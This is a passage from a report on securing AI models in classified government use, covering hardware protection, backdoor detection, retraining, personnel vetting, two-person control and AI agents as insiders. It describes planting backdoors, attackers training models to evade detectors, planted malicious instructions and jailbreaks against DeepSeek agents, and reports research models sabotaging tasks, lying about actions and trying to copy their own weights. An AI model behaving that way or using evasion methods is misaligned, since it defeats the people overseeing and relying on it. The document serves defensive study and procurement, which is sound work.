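Blackwell's reliance on the main processor is a serious weakness after TEE.fail, because an attack on an Intel or AMD chip can undermine an NVIDIA chip's protection. Under the draft, the accelerator itself would block the server's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and restore access only after encrypting the results. Even an administrator with full control of the server couldn't override the block.

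Signing code also provides only limited protection. A model runs as a long sequence of small operations, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or copying a block. Even if each operation is signed and harmless on its own, an attacker who controls their order might combine them to move weights out of protected memory. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or operators could merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination. The second remedy would avoid waiting for chipmakers but could be laborious.

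Physical protection is the hardest requirement to meet, because the weights must be unencrypted where the chip calculates with them. The draft calls for accelerators that detect tampering and suggests they could respond by erasing sensitive data. It also calls on chipmakers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, since someone who alters the chip itself could bypass every other protection.

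The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues also gave hardware a high priority. Among measures for AI security, they ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. They want the industry to develop the module, which governments cannot currently order.

VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Rubin generation offers encryption across a whole rack of accelerators. Designers have to build most such features into a chip before manufacturing starts, so Thiergart and colleagues urge buyers to write them into contracts years ahead. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 but leave open whether suitable accelerators will exist by then. Under the draft, buyers would test a sample of the chips on arrival to confirm that the server can't read protected memory and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.

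## Testing a model for hidden behaviour before accepting it

Signatures and attestation can confirm that an agency is running exactly the model its maker released. If someone at the maker planted a backdoor before release, the agency has to find it by testing the model. The tests it can run depend on what the maker hands over.

| Test | What the buyer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Its answers | Testers rarely hit the trigger by chance |
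| Searching for the trigger | Usually the weights, and often some idea of the harmful behaviour | Works much better on short fixed phrases than on topics |
| Statistics on the weights | The weights, and usually other models known to be clean or backdoored | Gets weaker as models grow |
| Probes on activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes | Access to the running model's internals | Responds only when a trigger is present |
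| Comparison with an earlier version | A version the buyer trusts | Versions also differ for innocent reasons |

### Questioning the model

Random questions almost never contain a rare trigger, but skilled auditors can follow up on anything odd. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well auditors do this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known errors in the software that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

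The result suggests that buyers are better placed if they get the weights, but the successful teams also had training data containing clues to the hidden aim, and a dishonest maker would be unlikely to supply that data.

A saboteur might also train a model to do worse at chosen tasks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Training a model on a single correct example brought back the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove sabotage.

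Some agencies can judge a model only by its answers. The single-server version of Gemini, for example, reportedly prevents customers from inspecting its weights. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for shifts in the meaning of a model's answers. It caught 85% of bad cases without a false alarm, but was tested on only one backdoored model. A tester would still need to ask something that triggers the hidden behaviour.

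Testing a model where it will run slightly improves the odds of finding a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers such as the user's city or a range of network addresses. If a classified network's addresses appear in the model's standing instructions, a backdoor could activate there but stay inactive during testing at the vendor's office.

### Searching for the trigger

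A buyer with the weights can use a method called trigger inversion to work backwards from a suspicious output to the input that causes it. Much of the evidence on this comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams wrote detection software, and NIST, the US standards institute, ran it on models the teams hadn't seen.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the programme, calls trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach. The report scores a detector by the chance that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.

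One of the four, BAIT, exploits the fact that language models write one token at a time. If an attacker has trained a model to give a fixed reply, the model tends to finish that reply once it has the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every possible first token and looks for one that leads to a continuation with suspiciously high probability.

The perfect scores depended on how NIST chose the models, because every planted backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely and the worst fell to about chance. Detectors in an earlier round on question answering did almost as well after the same change, so less reliable backdoors aren't always harder to find. An attacker could still gain a lot from an unreliable backdoor, such as one that makes a summariser leave out one company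 half the time.

Microsoft's scanner, which *The Trigger in the Haystack* presents, doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour to begin its search. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to corrupt them, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs using different settings. These often include pieces of the poisoned examples.
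2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It adds each candidate string to ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the string, the model becomes unusually certain of its answer, and the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes what the model does.

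The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. On three of the model families, BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the fixed-sentence backdoors, below its perfect score on TrojAI.

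The scanner can succeed without finding the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour. But its last step uses one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so an agency worried that a model might omit reports would have to write its own. Nobody has published how well that would work. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner needs the model files and should be one part of a wider defence.

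### When the trigger is a topic

The Microsoft scanner depends on the model leaking its trigger in the text it generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a simplified version of this idea on a model that misbehaved when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's unprompted text was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. The paper's own method ranked this sample second most suspicious, behind a meaningless number.

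Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *ToxScreen*, building about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the tester has the weights and knows what kind of harm to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model for comparison. Three automated search methods never found the trigger. They kept finding ordinary jailbreaks, meaning wording that gets past a model's refusals whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor.

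Trying tokens one at a time looked better. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, Hughes and colleagues had already put it on the list of about 24,000 tokens to try, so the result mainly shows that testers can recognise a trigger once they try it. Trying every pair of tokens from such a list on 150 prompts would require the model to generate about 86 billion answers.

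Some of the models had no special trigger phrase and responded negatively to prompts about Elon Musk. The most effective version of this backdoor worked between 55% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest in their collection, because a tester searching for odd tokens can't find it without already suspecting the person. The shipping company in the intelligence summariser would be just as hard to find.

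A backdoor tied to one topic can also respond to related topics, which makes it easier for testers to find. One model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A tester who tried any well-known American politician might have caught it. Lamerton and Roger greatly reduced these unintended responses by training their secretly loyal models on near misses, so a careful attacker can make such backdoors harder to find.

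Testers who know the harmful act may still be unable to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internals to work out triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they knew only the act. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the weights, and attackers who know the test

TrojAI teams looked for backdoors without running the model, by searching its weights for statistical oddities. This worked quickly on small models when the teams had similar models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

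*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a more precise method that needs no reference collection of poisoned models. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top token was part of the trigger. Khilar finalized the method before creating these backdoors, which makes the result more convincing, but the two models tested were tiny by current standards.

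Khilar also found two ways an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. In eight models trained to evade it, the trigger still came first in at least one part of the network but no longer did overall. A revised test might catch these models, but an attacker could then train against that test too.

An insider at an AI company is well placed to evade detection because they can run every published detector on their backdoored model and keep adjusting the model until it passes. One TrojAI team built such an attack, called GRASP, which got past detectors that search for triggers by making small changes to the input. Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that an attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match its trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages.

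A buyer should therefore keep some of its tests secret and change them between deliveries. TrojAI similarly tested detectors on models it withheld from the teams developing them. Detectors that did well on image models in one round often did poorly on models from another, and the teams might not have noticed this if they had evaluated their own detectors.

### Probes that watch for the moment of betrayal

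A probe is a simple formula that computes a score from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes in 2024 on the sleeper agent models described earlier. The probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 0.99 on the same scale as TrojAI's. MacDiarmid and colleagues built them without using the trigger, from the difference in activations between pairs of generic statements, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous.

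Despite this strong result, the probe doesn't solve the buyer's problem, because it has nothing to detect until somebody enters the trigger. It would be more useful as a monitor on the running system, where it could raise an alarm when a report about the shipping company arrives. The agency would need access to the model's internals. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cautions that the result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained against a known probe.

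TrojAI's evaluators found that the attacker's training method strongly affects how well probes detect backdoors. They tested probes, this time built using known triggers, on the backdoors in 40 language models. The probes scored 0.998 on average when the harmful text had always come straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the answer.

### Comparing a new model with a trusted one

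An agency that has used a model for a year without trouble can test a new version by running both versions on the same documents and comparing their answers. This requires only the answers, and it can work surprisingly well if the agency has some idea of what sabotage would look like.

Suppose the agency has 200,000 past batches of reports, and the company that triggers the backdoor appears in ten of them. The new summariser omits it all ten times. If the old summariser omits a typical company 30% of the time, ten omissions in a row would happen by luck about six times in a million. Even if the agency checks 50,000 names this way, it should expect less than one false alarm from luck. Some companies are so unimportant that any good summary omits them, but the agency can ignore these because the old summariser will omit them too.

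The test fails if the company isn't in the archive or if the attacker chose another kind of sabotage, such as slightly slanted wording. The old version may contain the same backdoor, particularly if the maker built the new version from it.

Standard benchmarks can also sometimes reveal a change. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors moved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10 percentage points but barely changed other scores. They compared each model with a clean one trained on otherwise matching data, which a buyer won't normally have. An ordinary update could easily move the score as much.

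Attackers can also train a model to match the original's activations and answers whenever the trigger is absent. Hughes and colleagues tried this on models with up to 8 billion parameters. It often worked for backdoors that made answers negative, but it mostly failed for backdoors that removed refusals, and it badly damaged the largest model.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or 1.8%, have a backdoor.

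The result depends heavily on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. The table uses the same test throughout.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Share of alarms that are real | Chance that a model which passes has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | About 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | About 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | About 1 in 87 |

An agency shouldn't reject a model or accuse its maker because of a single alarm, unless it already had good reason for suspicion. If it tests ten clean models a year, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The contract should therefore specify who investigates an alarm, how long they have, and whether the maker must provide training records and earlier versions of the model. Otherwise the agency will be tempted to ignore an alarm when it urgently needs the model.

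A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both tests had the accuracy above and their errors were independent, about 24% of models that failed both would have a backdoor. In practice, a quirk in a clean model could easily make it fail both.

A scanner that recovers a working trigger is much more useful to investigators than one that only gives a score, because they can type in the phrase and see how the model responds. This should reduce the false alarm rate, though a jailbreak can still look like a planted trigger.

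Published tests are too small to show whether a scanner's false alarm rate is low enough for procurement. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models it was tested on, but a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would do the same about once in 18 tries. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Even at 0.1%, slightly more than half the alarms would be false if 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor.

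### Sabotage or an accident of training

A model can behave badly in response to a particular input without anyone having planned it. Models pick up accidental patterns from their training data, and Reese and colleagues call the harmful ones "natural trojans". In one experiment, evaluators trained an ordinary image classifier on more than a million satellite pictures. Its accuracy on military facilities differed markedly for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. If a foreign supplier had delivered this model, an investigator might reasonably have suspected sabotage.

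In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that it had asked DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, to write code, sometimes adding irrelevant details about the customer. Without these details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. This rose to 27.2% when CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service can't explain the results.

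CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code for these customers. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line had given it negative associations with certain groups, which affected its coding. This explanation seems better, because the sensitive topics are the ones Chinese developers have to train their models on anyway, and a saboteur would probably want more than eight extra flawed programs in every hundred. But a weak effect is also easy to deny and hard to find. A tester would need roughly 400 programs with the Tibet detail and 400 without it for a good chance of noticing the difference.

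The US government's CAISI has also tested DeepSeek's models. It reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These general weaknesses are good reasons to keep the model away from sensitive work, but the tests that found them weren't designed to find hidden triggers.

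An agency can reject a model that writes worse code for some customers without determining why it does so. The maker's intent matters more for the other products the agency has bought from it, because deliberate sabotage would cast doubt on those too, while an accident may affect only one model. Investigators may never be able to determine intent from the weights alone, and would need to see how the maker chose its training data.

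### Retraining a suspect model

Ordinary retraining is not a reliable substitute for this testing. It removed most of the backdoor in some of the experiments described earlier but failed in others, including the original sleeper agent work. More specialised methods can do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that one of them, targeted latent adversarial training, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

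Another approach is to delete parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on only a few of them. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components, backdoors that switched off refusals worked about 7% to 10% of the time instead of 21%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative were harder to remove. Similar cuts lowered their success rate only from 46% to about 26% and damaged the models' general knowledge about as much. Removing 90% of the components left the models guessing on the knowledge test, yet the backdoor worked more often than before.

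Removing the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not stop the hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when triggered. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the switch, while blocking others suppressed the switch. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* therefore separately measures whether a retrained model still recognises its trigger and whether it still carries out the harmful act. A model that recognises the trigger but no longer acts on it may look clean in an ordinary test.

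When TrojAI ended, removing hidden behaviour from a model was still an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues conclude that the methods they tried can reduce the threat but can't guarantee that a model is clean. An agency that retrains a model should test it again afterwards and keep the original in case investigators need it.

Retraining also requires data, which may be poisoned. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe reliable detection of adversarial content in incoming data as "an open research problem" and call for more research, without assuming that it will succeed. An agency can reduce the risk by retraining on documents its own staff wrote, but the people who select those documents could then plant a backdoor.

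## Vetting, two-person control and monitoring

Most technical defences of model weights depend on people who hold signing keys, approve transfers, check attestation reports or choose documents for retraining. Governments therefore vet people before giving them access and monitor what they do with it. They can also require a second person for the most dangerous actions.

### Clearances and continuous vetting

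A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. In the United States, investigators look at an applicant's criminal record, finances and foreign contacts, and may interview people who know them. This initial investigation covers the applicant's life before they had access. The government traditionally repeated the investigation about every five years for Top Secret clearances, so someone who fell into debt in the first year might not attract attention until the fifth.

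Continuous vetting has largely replaced these reinvestigations. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, describes it as ongoing automated checks of public and government records that raise alerts for investigators to follow up. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) retired periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. DCSA also planned to begin enrolling contractors' cleared staff in April in Rap Back, an FBI service that sends an alert when the police arrest someone whose fingerprints are on file. Including them matters because contractors hold some of the most powerful positions around a classified model.

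Record checks should catch an arrest or a bankruptcy much sooner than the old system did, but they are weaker against someone who leaves no trace in the records. A good career history also offers limited reassurance. Peter Williams had worked for an intelligence agency before he sold exploits from an air-gapped network to a Russian broker.

### What Executive Order 13587 requires

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after the army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning had passed classified files to WikiLeaks. The order, reproduced in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), covers all agencies that operate or use classified computer networks, and their contractors. Each agency must run an insider-threat programme, put a senior official in charge of safeguarding its classified information, and assess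 its own compliance.

Minimum standards that followed in November 2012 require agencies to be able to monitor user activity on all classified networks, which means recording actions such as opening, copying and printing files. Cleared employees must sign an agreement that this record can be used against them. The programme's staff also get access to personnel files, travel records, financial disclosures and polygraph results, so that they can connect an unusual download with, for example, an unreported foreign trip. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* (2018) encourages agencies to go further and monitor every networked government device that cleared staff can use.

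The standards define an insider threat as harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", and accidents are common. ExecutiveGov reports that DCSA recorded 815 security violations at contractors' sites in fiscal year 2025. Nearly 60% were data spills, in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. If a model were fine-tuned on secret reports, an engineer who copied it to an unclassified office server for debugging would cause a data spill.

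Weights should be easier to monitor than documents. An analyst may have good reasons to open hundreds of reports in a week, but a server mostly reads its complete set of weights when it starts the model. Security staff should investigate any full read that isn't explained by a restart, backup or integrity check.

The log is useful only if the person it records can't edit it, so the server should immediately send each entry to a machine that other people run. This is separation of duties, which means giving different parts of a sensitive job to different people. For the same reason, the engineer who converts a model to lower precision shouldn't approve the result. Williams's employer broke this principle when it had him oversee the investigation into his own thefts.

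### Two-person control for the weights

Two-person control requires two people to agree to a single action. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues require it for critical operations on protected models. They suggest including operations on the keys that protect those models, but let each organisation draw up its own list of critical operations.

| Operation | What one dishonest person could do alone | What the second person should check |
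|---|---|---|
| Exporting weights to a drive or another system | Steal the model | The destination, the reason and who will carry the drive |
| Replacing weights, adapters or prompt templates | Sabotage the model | That the new files match the approved hashes |
| Signing a release | Make a sabotaged model pass later integrity checks | Where the files came from, and that the tests covered these exact files |
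| Releasing a decryption key | Unlock a stolen copy | That the request comes from a registered machine running approved software |

A written two-person rule does little to stop an administrator who can ignore it, but splitting a key between two people makes the rule much harder to ignore. If the key is 1011, a computer generates a random share, such as 0110, for the first person. The second person's share is then 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the first share differ and a 0 elsewhere. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back 1011. Someone with only one share learns nothing about the key, because every four-bit key is still possible. The same method works for a real 256-bit key.

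With only two shares, the model stays locked if either person is ill. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 lets any two of three people recover the key. Suppose the key is 7. The computer picks a random slope, such as 3, to form the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The three people receive the points f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. Any two points determine the line and therefore f(0), which is 7. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that one point gives no information about the key.

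If each person is available 90% of the time, two named people are both available 81% of the time, but at least two out of three are available 97% of the time. The drawback is that three pairs could conspire instead of one.

Whoever controls the computer that combines the key shares could copy the complete key, so the agency should combine them only inside dedicated key-storage hardware. The agency should also protect each person's account from the other person and from any single administrator who could reset both passwords and then act as both people.

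### What a second person is worth

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody on a team tries to steal the weights, and that any export with the required approval succeeds. Let q be the chance that the approver knowingly helps, and r the chance that an honest approver lets the bad request through. These figures are invented, but the formula shows what matters:

chance of theft = 1% × [q + (1 − q)r]

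| Situation | q | r | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second person | – | – | 1 in 100 |
| An independent, careful approver | 0.1% | 0% | 1 in 100,000 |
| The thief can choose a friend as approver | 5% | 0% | 1 in 2,000 |
| The approver misses one bad request in five | 0.1% | 20% | 1 in 500 |
| The same approver, but the thief can try ten times | 0.1% | 89% | 1 in 110 |

An independent and careful approver makes theft a thousand times less likely. Collusion removes most of that benefit, and careless approval removes even more. In the last row, the second person hardly helps, because a refusal has no consequences and the thief can ask again. Refused exports should therefore be reported to someone outside the team.

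Agencies should require two people for only a few operations, because someone who approves 40 exports a day will probably not read each request as carefully as someone who approves two a year. NIST, in the control that Thiergart and colleagues build on, suggests rotating the approvers, which makes it harder for a thief to arrange for an accomplice to be on duty.

### The five levels in the SL5 draft

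Government clearances cover the people who run a classified network, but not necessarily the AI company staff who trained the model. The SL5 draft, which is aimed at AI companies, assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL).

| Level | What the draft attaches to it |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company access; a standard non-disclosure agreement; re-screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | The same kind of agreement, with periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, as at SenL-1 |
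| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and their references; notice of travel; a signed acknowledgement of two-person rules |
| SenL-5 | Custody of weights; intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving the company; re-screening every 13 months |

Employees at every level fill in a form modelled on the SF-86, the government's clearance questionnaire. People at SenL-5 may enter a "Red Zone", an area that holds the protected network, without an escort. Everyone else, including a vendor's repair engineer, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout. Two authorised people must be in the zone at all times. Whenever two people authorise an operation on the weights, at least one SenL-5 custodian must take part.

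The draft also bans interactive coding inside the weight enclaves, so programmers can't type a command and immediately see the result. All code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs there. This prevents an insider from writing a program on the spot to copy the weights, and it lets investigators examine every program that ran. It also makes repairs harder, because engineers can't try a quick fix on the live system.

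Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet their staff well enough on their own, because "private-sector vetting is inherently limited". A company can use only the sources that private employers may legally consult. A government can search criminal and intelligence files, require polygraph tests for some jobs and receive FBI alerts. An applicant who lies to government investigators also commits a crime.

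The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later revision of this part of the draft, offers companies two options. They can partner with the government and use its investigators, which provides "the strongest assurance" but may require new legislation, or they can use the SenL system alone. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists the problem of how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. AI companies would lose many of their researchers if they excluded non-US citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends technology control plans, which defence contractors already use to screen foreign staff and restrict what each can access.

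### The NSA after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working for the NSA in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. In June 2013 the NSA began a set of reforms called Secure the Net, which eventually included 40 initiatives. Two years later it told Congress that it had finished 34 of them.

In 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General checked seven of the initiatives that concerned administrators and other users with special access. The NSA had carried out two and partly carried out two more. It had not effectively implemented the other three, which were to monitor these users, reduce their number, and have fewer "data transfer agents", the people allowed to move files on removable media.

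The NSA couldn't show how many privileged users it had before the leak, because it had kept the count in a manual spreadsheet it no longer had. It made some of these users reapply for their access, but the total then rose steadily. Its list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before the leak. Officials asked everyone who wanted the role to apply, and received fewer applications than the number of agents in an earlier estimate, which they couldn't support. They recorded the difference as a reduction and marked the initiative complete. The number of agents grew throughout the following year.

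Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms was one of the partly completed initiatives. Auditors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside three of the four sites they visited. In the probability example, this is like a second person who checks visitors at the door but doesn't watch what they do afterwards.

The NSA replied that it had made extensive progress in a short time while carrying on with its mission, and the inspector general accepted that the agency had reduced some of the risk. But Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the agency's own inspector general still found two-person controls improperly implemented. Defense One (2019) reported the same failing a year later, along with removable media that staff had not properly scanned for viruses.

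The NSA struggled for six years with two-person control, which sounds simple, despite having more money, expertise and motivation than almost any other organisation. An agency that says it has two-person control over its model weights should be able to produce a current list of everyone who can copy them and everyone who can carry a drive out.

### The unmonitored network at the CIA

In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA learned from this announcement that an employee had stolen the tools about a year earlier. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the theft in 2022.

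The tools came from DevLAN, a software development network. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), DevLAN was accredited and met all the agency's requirements at the time. However, its users shared administrator passwords and could access old data indefinitely, and it had no effective controls on removable media. It also had no monitoring of user activity. The national standards had called for monitoring on all classified networks since 2012, but the CIA didn't require it on "mission systems", which operational units ran outside the main IT department.

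Without good logs, the task force could say only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A 500-gigabyte model would fall near the bottom of that range. The task force added that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead of a publisher, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the tools. One reason it gave was the folder's size, several terabytes, which made it harder to export. This supports the idea that the size of model weights helps to protect them, but the Gold folder was also better protected than the rest, so size may be only part of the explanation.

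DevLAN resembles a classified AI system more closely than the NSA's main networks do. A technical team may install a model on its own supercomputer or server rack for one mission, under pressure to get it working. If nobody extends the agency's usual monitoring to that machine, it can pass accreditation and a theft from it can still go unnoticed. No public account describes how the laboratories monitor access to the weights on Venado, or how the military does so on its IL6 and IL7 networks.

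### AI agents as insiders

Some users on these networks are now AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running software and opening files. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that agencies should treat these agents as potential insiders. The memorandum was published in June by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

The argument for treating AI models as insiders starts from the official definition of insider threat, which requires authorised access and harm done with it, intended or not. AI models increasingly have such access. They run on IL6 and IL7 networks, and Pentagon staff can create agents on GenAI.mil that work with sensitive unclassified data. In research settings, models have also sabotaged tasks, lied about their actions, secretly obtained access to restricted tools and tried to copy their own weights.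 Yet most insider-threat policies, including the 2012 standards, define an insider as a person, so no programme is clearly responsible for monitoring the models. The SL5 draft calls misaligned models "a distinct form of insider threat" but leaves controls specific to them for a later version.

Pistillo and colleagues make three main recommendations:

- Before deployment, test each model adversarially in the circumstances in which the agency will use it.
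- During deployment, monitor it continuously, and report and promptly block harmful actions.
- Add controls that prevent serious harm even if a model gets past both the tests and the monitoring.

One proposal is for agencies to decide in advance what behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access, much as they revoke a person's clearance for certain conduct.

The behavioural evidence comes mostly from artificial experiments, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models that misbehave in them won't necessarily do so in ordinary use. The break-in at Hugging Face is stronger evidence that models can cross real security boundaries, because OpenAI's models did so while looking for the answers to a test. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would turn against the agency using it.

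Comparing AI models with human insiders can mislead, and Pistillo and colleagues seem to overstate the similarity when they call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. Much of human vetting looks for debts, foreign contacts and grievances, but an AI model has no bank account or travel history to check. The threat of prison doesn't deter it in any obvious way. A model's record, unlike a person's, may be little guide to future conduct once the developer replaces the model with a new version. Even a well-behaved model may follow hostile instructions hidden in a document it reads.

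The largest difference is in two-person control. This control relies on two officers having separate lives and usually separate motives, which makes it very unlikely that both are dishonest. Copies of one model share the same weights and any backdoor in them, so if one copy requests a harmful action and another reviews it, q in the earlier formula could be close to 100%. Even two different models may share training data. An agent shouldn't count as either of the two people who approve an export or a key release.

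Other differences make an AI model easier to control than an employee. An agency can run a model through the same situation a thousand times, record everything it reads and writes without invading anyone's privacy, and revoke its access in seconds. The agency can also give each agent a separate account with only the permissions its task needs. An agent that summarises reports, for example, does not need read access to its own weight files. Separate accounts also make it possible to tell from the log whether a person or an agent opened a file.

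The recommendations therefore hold up fairly well against the objection, because it makes sense to test, monitor and restrict software whether or not anyone calls it an insider. The memorandum's call for the government to address AI insider risk "as it has successfully done" with human insiders is less convincing. According to the reviews of the NSA and the CIA, monitoring didn't cover the people and systems that most needed it, and agencies could easily repeat that mistake with AI agents.

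### What the controls cost

The Performance Accountability Council projected that vetting for high-risk positions would take about 146 days from start to finish in the spring of 2026, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. That was down from 220 days in the summer of 2025, but the target is 75. The number of investigations waiting at DCSA rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter, partly because continuous vetting produces alerts that need investigating. GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance grew between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. An agency that needs a specialist to repair a faulty model within a month therefore has to find one who already holds a clearance.

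Two-person rules also need a lot of staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, or about five allowing for holidays and training. Keeping two on duty takes about ten. All ten would need SenL-5 status to work unescorted in a Red Zone, and each extra person with that status is another potential insider. An agency can reduce the number of staff by locking the room and opening it only when two people have work to do there.

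Monitoring intrudes on the people it covers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The CIA task force complained that poor communication between medical, personnel and security staff had kept the agency from recognising insider threats. Fixing this means giving security officers more access to their colleagues' health and employment records. The NIST guidance in the SL5 draft says that disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime, but also warns that using personnel records raises serious privacy concerns. Some US states also restrict how far companies can monitor their staff.

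A disgruntled employee in conflict with a manager may also be a whistleblower. Executive Order 13587 forbids insider-threat programmes from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, and the 2012 policy requires agencies to tell employees how they are protected against retaliatory monitoring. An employee who knows that the agency records every file they open may still hesitate to collect evidence for an inspector general. There are no figures on how often this happens, and people who stay silent are hard to count.

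This could weaken security as well as accountability. An engineer who suspects that a supervisor approved altered weights, or that staff ignore a two-person rule, may be the agency's best chance of discovering the problem. Agencies therefore need a reporting channel whose records the insider-threat team and the engineer's managers can't see.

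## Legal requirements for suppliers and the dispute over Anthropic

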